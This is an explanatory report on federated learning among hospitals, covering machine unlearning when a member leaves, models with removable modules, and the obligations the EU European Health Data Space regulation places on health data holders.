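C's exclusion is also hard to enforce because C needs a copy of the current model for each round of training. The gateway can block C's requests to the federation's model service, but it can't stop C from using its local copy for purposes other than training. The members would need locked-down software at C's site or a contract that forbids such use.

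### When a hospital leaves

Software can stop a hospital's participation at the next round, but the existing model still reflects the hospital's past updates because later rounds built on them. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* that it is legally untested whether the GDPR's right to erasure extends to a trained model. An exit clause may still promise to remove the influence of a hospital's updates, in which case the members need a way to do so.

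Retraining from the beginning without the hospital gives the strongest assurance that its contribution has been removed. This can take weeks for a very large model but is often practical for a small one. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports an alternative that took 295 seconds on one dataset, 18 times faster than retraining. Retraining must have taken about an hour and a half, which few hospitals would consider too long. Porter and colleagues recommend full retraining as the default for small models. The remaining hospitals would have to test the new model before using it in care, whichever removal method was used.

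Federated unlearning instead adjusts the existing model to resemble one retrained without the departing hospital. One method trains the model to make larger errors on that hospital's records. Others subtract its stored updates or recalculate the training history from the other hospitals' updates. The remaining hospitals then usually train for a few more rounds to recover lost accuracy. Many of these methods need the departing hospital's records or its individual updates. A hospital that leaves after a dispute may refuse to help, and a coordinator that used secure aggregation never had the individual updates.

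Chen and Shu (2026), in *Lethe*, ran the broadest test so far, comparing 12 methods on 16 medical datasets, mostly with simulated hospitals. The table shows four of them, with speed and accuracy measured on blood cell images. The last column gives the score of a membership inference attack on images of bowel polyps, where 0.5 again means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Method | Speed compared with retraining | Accuracy on the remaining hospitals' data | Membership attack |
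|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 1 | 60.4% | Reference |
| Increase errors on the departed hospital's data (gradient ascent) | 22 times as fast | 7.3% | 0.77 |
| Subtract stored changes and add noise (FedRecovery) | 15 times as fast | 61.5% | 0.77 |
| Imitate a model that hides the correct answers (FedQUIT) | 25 times as fast | 61.4% | 0.61 |
| Recalculate from stored updates (FedEraser) | 0.6 times as fast | 65.1% | 0.51 |

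Gradient ascent ruined the blood cell model. On the first set of polyp images, every fast method that preserved accuracy left a detectable trace of the patients whose data was meant to be removed, with attack scores between 0.61 and 0.77. FedEraser left almost no trace on those images, but it scored 0.65 on a second set of polyp images and was slower than retraining on the blood cell data. FedQUIT did better on skin images, with a score of 0.52. A federation therefore cannot choose a method from published results and assume that it will work on its own data.

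A departing hospital would also struggle to check that its influence had been removed. On the polyp images, even the fully retrained model outlined the absent hospital's polyps almost as well as the original model, with a Dice score of 0.56 compared with 0.57, because it had learned the task from the other hospitals. Good performance on the departing hospital's images therefore doesn't show that its influence remains. Chen and Shu used retrained models to calibrate their membership attack, so a federation that wanted the same evidence would have to do some of the retraining it was trying to avoid.

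A departing hospital's contribution is harder to remove from the model when that hospital was the only source of a diagnosis. Chen and Shu advise federations to estimate the difficulty first and to retrain the model fully in hard cases. Removing hospitals that have patients with rare diagnoses could therefore require the most computation.

Audit records help with any of these methods, because the members must know which versions of the model a hospital helped to train. Porter and colleagues write that removal must reach every model version and every service that uses one. They add that most health systems lack the tools to trace data that far.

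### Models with removable parts

A federation can avoid much of this work by keeping each member's contribution in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own data, leaving the public part unchanged. A router then determines which experts process each piece of text.

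An owner can withdraw by having its expert deleted. No retraining is necessary because no other part learned from that owner's data. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but performed about as well as before on other tasks.

The separation lowers accuracy. With four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points across a set of tests, compared with 51.5 for a similar model trained on the pooled data with about twice the computing. The separation also does not guarantee privacy while the expert is in use. The researchers extracted 0.7% of a sample of 10,000 mathematical documents almost word for word when the model included the mathematics expert, and 0.1% from a model not trained on them. They recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

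Shi and colleagues used public texts to stand in for private collections, and each expert was far larger than most hospitals could afford to train. Chen and Shu propose a similar design for medical images, in which each hospital adds a small removable module to a shared model. Removing the module would remove the hospital's whole contribution only if the hospitals had not also trained the shared model together. In MELLODDY, for example, a company could have deleted its private head, but this would not have undone the effect of its molecules on the common trunk.

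### Which fears this addresses

| Fear | What the software can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by another member | Refuse requests outside the agreed study, role or purpose | Harmful code or false updates within an approved study |
| Runs without approval | Stop a hospital's training when its approval expires | Wrong dates or badly written rules |
| Missing records | Sign an entry for every decision | Entries that the operator leaves out |
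| Unequal benefit | Enforce whatever division of rights the members choose | Whether that division is fair |
| Liability | Show who requested which action and when | Who pays for a leak or a wrong diagnosis |
| Use of a copied model | Refuse access through the federation's own service | Anything a former member does with its copy |

The first three fears belong mostly to security officers, ethics committees and lawyers. In the federations that Kuo and colleagues heard about, these people had to rely on the coordinator. With signed decisions, they could check for themselves, which could matter most to small hospitals outside the inner circle. Signed decisions would give a finance director who sees no benefit in joining no new reason to agree. FLA3's and Open Health's developers have not measured whether the checks changed any hospital's decision.

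## A legal duty to make data available: the European Health Data Space

Contracts, rewards and software permissions all leave a hospital free to refuse, but a European Union law now takes away part of that freedom. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), under which organisations that hold health data must supply them for approved projects. The law calls this secondary use, as when a researcher reuses a scan that a hospital took to treat a patient. The permitted purposes include scientific research, explicitly including the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms. Both companies and universities can apply, but nobody may use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums.

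The duty covers hospitals, care homes, registries, research organisations and companies that develop health products. Individuals and very small businesses are exempt unless their country decides otherwise. It applies to 17 categories of data, including health records, genetic data, biobanks, clinical trials and data from medical devices. The regulation sets no clear limit on how old the data can be, so it probably also covers records hospitals collected before it existed, according to Inside Privacy's *The European Health Data Space from the health data holders perspective*.

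### From application to result

1. The hospital describes its datasets for a public national catalogue, even if nobody has asked for them, and checks the descriptions every year.
2. A researcher or company applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each country must designate. The application sets out the purpose, the data, the safeguards and the computing tools the project needs. One application can cover several countries.
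3. The access body decides within three months, which it can extend to six. It must refuse if the applicant asks for more data than the purpose requires.
4. If it grants a permit, it requests the data. The hospital has three months to deliver them, and the access body can allow three more.
5. The access body prepares the data and makes them available, normally within two months of receiving them. Users get anonymous data if these are enough for the purpose, and otherwise data with codes in place of patients' identities.
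6. The user works in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs all activity. The user can take out only non-personal data and normally has to publish the results within 18 months of finishing.

If everyone used all the time the law allows, a project would wait eight months for its data, or 14 with both extensions. These totals are based on legal limits, not measured waits, and the access body can set a longer period for the fifth step. The Munich and Rome pilot also took 14 months from proposal to first calculation.

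The final step, taking the trained model away, may be the hardest for an AI developer. The European Data Protection Board has warned that a trained model can contain personal data, so the access body would first have to judge whether the model is anonymous. A user who extracts personal data risks a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

### The timetable in December 2026

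No hospital has to supply data under the EHDS yet.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | The regulation entered into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to set rules on application forms, secure environments and dataset descriptions |
| 26 March 2029 | The duty to supply data begins for most categories, including health records, registries and biobanks |
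| 26 March 2031 | The duty extends to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and environmental factors |
| 26 March 2033 | Deadline for the Commission's first evaluation, including the costs and benefits of secondary use |

No amendment appears to have changed these dates. As late as September 2026, Redacción Médica's *Europa aprueba el uso de la identidad digital para unificar los historiales* (2026) gave 26 March 2029 as the date when new EHDS rules on digital identity become binding. The Digital Omnibus, which the Council of the European Union was still considering in 2026, would consolidate the EU's general data laws. That could affect provisions that the EHDS borrows from them, such as the procedure for settling fee disputes.

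The European Commission is issuing the detailed rules gradually. ICT&health's *EHDS* reported in October 2026 that the Commission had published three sets of rules, including one on how to describe datasets. The Commission chose a common format, HealthDCAT-AP, for these descriptions. Draft rules on HealthData@EU, the network that will link national systems, were open for comment until 29 September, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

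### Costs and credit

Suppose a hospital spends €30,000 extracting and coding records, and the access body spends €10,000 handling the application. The access body can send the user a single bill for €40,000 and pass €30,000 on to the hospital. If the hospital and the user cannot agree on the hospital's share within a month of the permit being issued, the access body can set it.

The regulation lets fees cover all or part of the costs, so compensation is possible but not guaranteed. Countries may also reduce the fees for university researchers and public bodies, which could leave someone else to pay the difference. A public hospital should not charge for the original cost of collecting its data, so at best it breaks even. It also has no right to a model trained on its records.

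The hospital also loses the promise of authorship, which helped attract members to voluntary federations. RACOON and the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative both offered it. According to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory statements that precede its binding articles), data holders should not require users to publish jointly with them. Under the EHDS, users only have to acknowledge where the data came from.

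Hospitals may benefit by getting better data back. The recitals state that if a user corrects or annotates a dataset, the original holder should get the improved version free of charge. A hospital that supplied unmarked scans might get them back with tumours outlined, although countries can set their own rules on this.

### Trade secrets and patients' choices

A hospital or company cannot refuse to supply data simply because they are commercially valuable. It has to tell the access body which parts contain trade secrets or intellectual property and explain why they need protection. The access body can then require a contract between the holder and the user, or configure the secure environment to hide the sensitive parts. It must refuse access if there is a serious risk that it cannot deal with satisfactorily. Either side can file a complaint.

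This gives a company with secret trial results a reasonable way to protect them. It may do less for a hospital that fears helping a rival, because patient records are not a trade secret just because a competitor could use them to train a better model. In a voluntary federation, that hospital could have stayed out or demanded better terms.

Patients, unlike their hospitals, can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can later change their mind. An opt-out affects only permits that the access body grants afterwards, so a project that already has a permit can continue to use the patient's record. Under strict conditions, countries may allow public health bodies, and others carrying out public health tasks for the authorities, to use the data of people who have opted out.

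For most data, countries can no longer add a requirement for patients' consent, but they can add stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps. Unlike in a voluntary federation, a hospital's lawyers don't have to find a separate legal basis under the GDPR for giving records to the access body, because the duty to supply data is itself one.

### Penalties for refusing

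An access body can fine a hospital for each day of delay if the hospital misses its deadlines or withholds data, clearly intending to obstruct their use. It can bar a repeat offender from applying for other holders' data for up to five years, while the offender must still supply its own. A teaching hospital that does a lot of research might fear the ban more than a fine. A hospital that breaches its duties as a data holder can face a separate fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

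But many European hospitals are public, and each country decides whether and how far these larger fines apply to public bodies. National law also sets the size of the daily penalties. *D4.1 Guideline for health data access bodies on fees and penalties* (Baussand and Valieri, 2026) offers access bodies guidance from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project preparing for the EHDS. The Commission's own guidelines on enforcement are not due until March 2032, three years after the duty begins. Until then, similar refusals could have quite different consequences in different countries.

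### Does the duty extend to federated training?

The binding articles require a hospital to supply data, but not to join a federation, train a model on its own computers or send out updates. The hospital has to supply only data it already holds, so nobody can use the EHDS to make its radiologists outline tumours.

One recital does favour the idea behind federated learning. For projects across several countries, it calls for "bringing questions to data instead of moving those data" whenever possible. But the standard procedure moves the data, because the hospital sends a copy to the access body. The regulation allows other arrangements, and planners are considering a further one:

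| Arrangement | Where the records go | Where training takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Standard permit | To the access body | In the access body's secure environment |
| Trusted data holder | They stay with the holder | In the holder's own secure environment |
| Commission environment | To a system run by the Commission | In that system, on data from several countries |
| Linked secure environments (under discussion) | To several environments, which do not exchange records | In each environment, with some exchange of results |

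The second arrangement, the trusted holder, is the closest the regulation comes to making a hospital run computations for outsiders. SPMS's *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a leaflet from Portugal's health IT agency, describes trusted holders as organisations that have a secure environment and can help the access body. They assess applications and recommend a decision, but the access body makes the final one. A large hospital might like this role because it would know who wanted its data and would not have to send copies elsewhere. But hospitals have to apply for the status, and countries can choose not to offer it.

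The fourth arrangement would be true federated training if the environments exchanged model updates. TEHDAS2's *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* lists federated computing among its subjects, so the people preparing the system have it in mind. The difficulty is that access bodies must check everything a user asks to download. RACOON's six hospitals trained for 1,000 rounds and sent 6,000 updates. If each counted as a download, staff could not realistically review them all by hand. The technical rules would have to allow automatic checks, or treat an exchange between two approved environments differently from a download.

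Simpler statistics would fit more easily. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* (Carinci, Fava and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 publications on methods in which each site sends out intermediate results instead of records. The four reviewers, one of whom works at the Commission's research centre, wanted methods for comparing countries on measures such as cancer survival and diabetes complications, and left out machine learning.

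In the reviewed studies, distributed versions of standard statistical models consistently gave results close to those from pooled data. Some of these methods exchange results over many rounds, but one, ODAL, needs only a single exchange. With six sites, an access body would have to check six summaries instead of thousands of updates. RACOON's simpler alternative, which averages the predictions of locally trained models, would have a similar advantage because each site would release only one model. Each model would still have to qualify as anonymous.

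Existing federations can carry on as before, because the regulation does not replace voluntary agreements. But it weakens the position of a hospital that stays out, because a member of the federation could apply for a permit to use that hospital's records, even though nobody can force the hospital to join.

### The case for compulsion

The European Parliament and Council argue that large quantities of health data already exist but holders often do not make them available, which limits research and policymaking. They want all holders to contribute and datasets to be as complete as possible. They also object to holders discouraging users with unjustified fees.

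The legal duty also deals with free riding, which voluntary schemes struggle to prevent, because a hospital can no longer wait for others to supply the data. It covers even large hospitals that have little to gain from joining a federation.

This argument is strongest for projects that can use records as they are, such as those that predict complications from laboratory results. It is weaker for federated training that needs new annotations or continuing help from hospital staff, because the law does not require either.

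### The case against

CPME, which represents Europe's doctors, is worried about the workload. Responding to the draft rules on describing datasets in its *Feedback on Commission Implementing Regulation laying down the minimum metadata elements* (May 2026), it stressed that doctors' main task is to diagnose and treat patients. The legislators accept that secondary use will require extra resources, particularly in public healthcare, and write that the EU and its member countries still need to find a fair way to share the cost.

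A hospital could also comply without being helpful. The penalties target data delivered late or not at all, and even a dataset in the lowest quality class must be made available. Datasets that hospitals collect with public funding need a label describing features such as completeness and accuracy, which would at least warn users of poor quality. But users could not learn from a label what a blood pressure reading meant in a particular department. Members of the Nordic-Baltic network wanted to work together and still spent months agreeing on matters of this kind.

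Central storage is a more serious objection for hospitals that chose federated learning to avoid it. The legislators acknowledge that processing large amounts of health data raises the risk of unauthorised access. Secure environments limit who can enter, and independent auditors must check them. Still, a permit can last 20 years with its extension, and the access body then has six months to delete the data, so a copy could exist outside the hospital that collected it for more than 20 years.

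A leak could damage trust in the whole system. The regulation warns that if someone re-identified patients, particularly those with rare diseases, people might stop accepting secondary use. More patients would then probably opt out, and if they differed from those who remained, models trained on the data would work less well for people like them. A hospital might also lose its patients' trust over a project it had no power to refuse.

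### Evidence from systems already running

The EHDS duties on secondary use do not apply until 2029, so there are no data yet on their outcomes. Finland has the closest existing system. A Finnish law of 2019 set up Findata, an authority that grants permits to use health and social data from several organisations, collects the data and provides a secure environment for analysing them. It may have helped inspire the EHDS. Finnish researchers have complained about delays and costs, which gives some support to the critics, but we cannot tell from these complaints how often hospitals delivered data late or supplied poor data. Findata also brings records together, so even exact waiting times would be weak evidence of whether hospitals had become more willing to train models on site.

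The American ban on obstructing the exchange of health records is also partly comparable, but the government had imposed no penalties under it by March 2026. If countries enforce the EHDS, it will test a stronger version of the same approach.

Access bodies will have to publish reports every two years on the number of permits, the average wait for data, the fines they imposed and the AI applications users developed. If the first reporting period starts in March 2029, the first reports would be due by about September 2031. They could show whether a legal duty gets data to researchers quickly, but they will not have to include the number of hospitals that take part in federated training.
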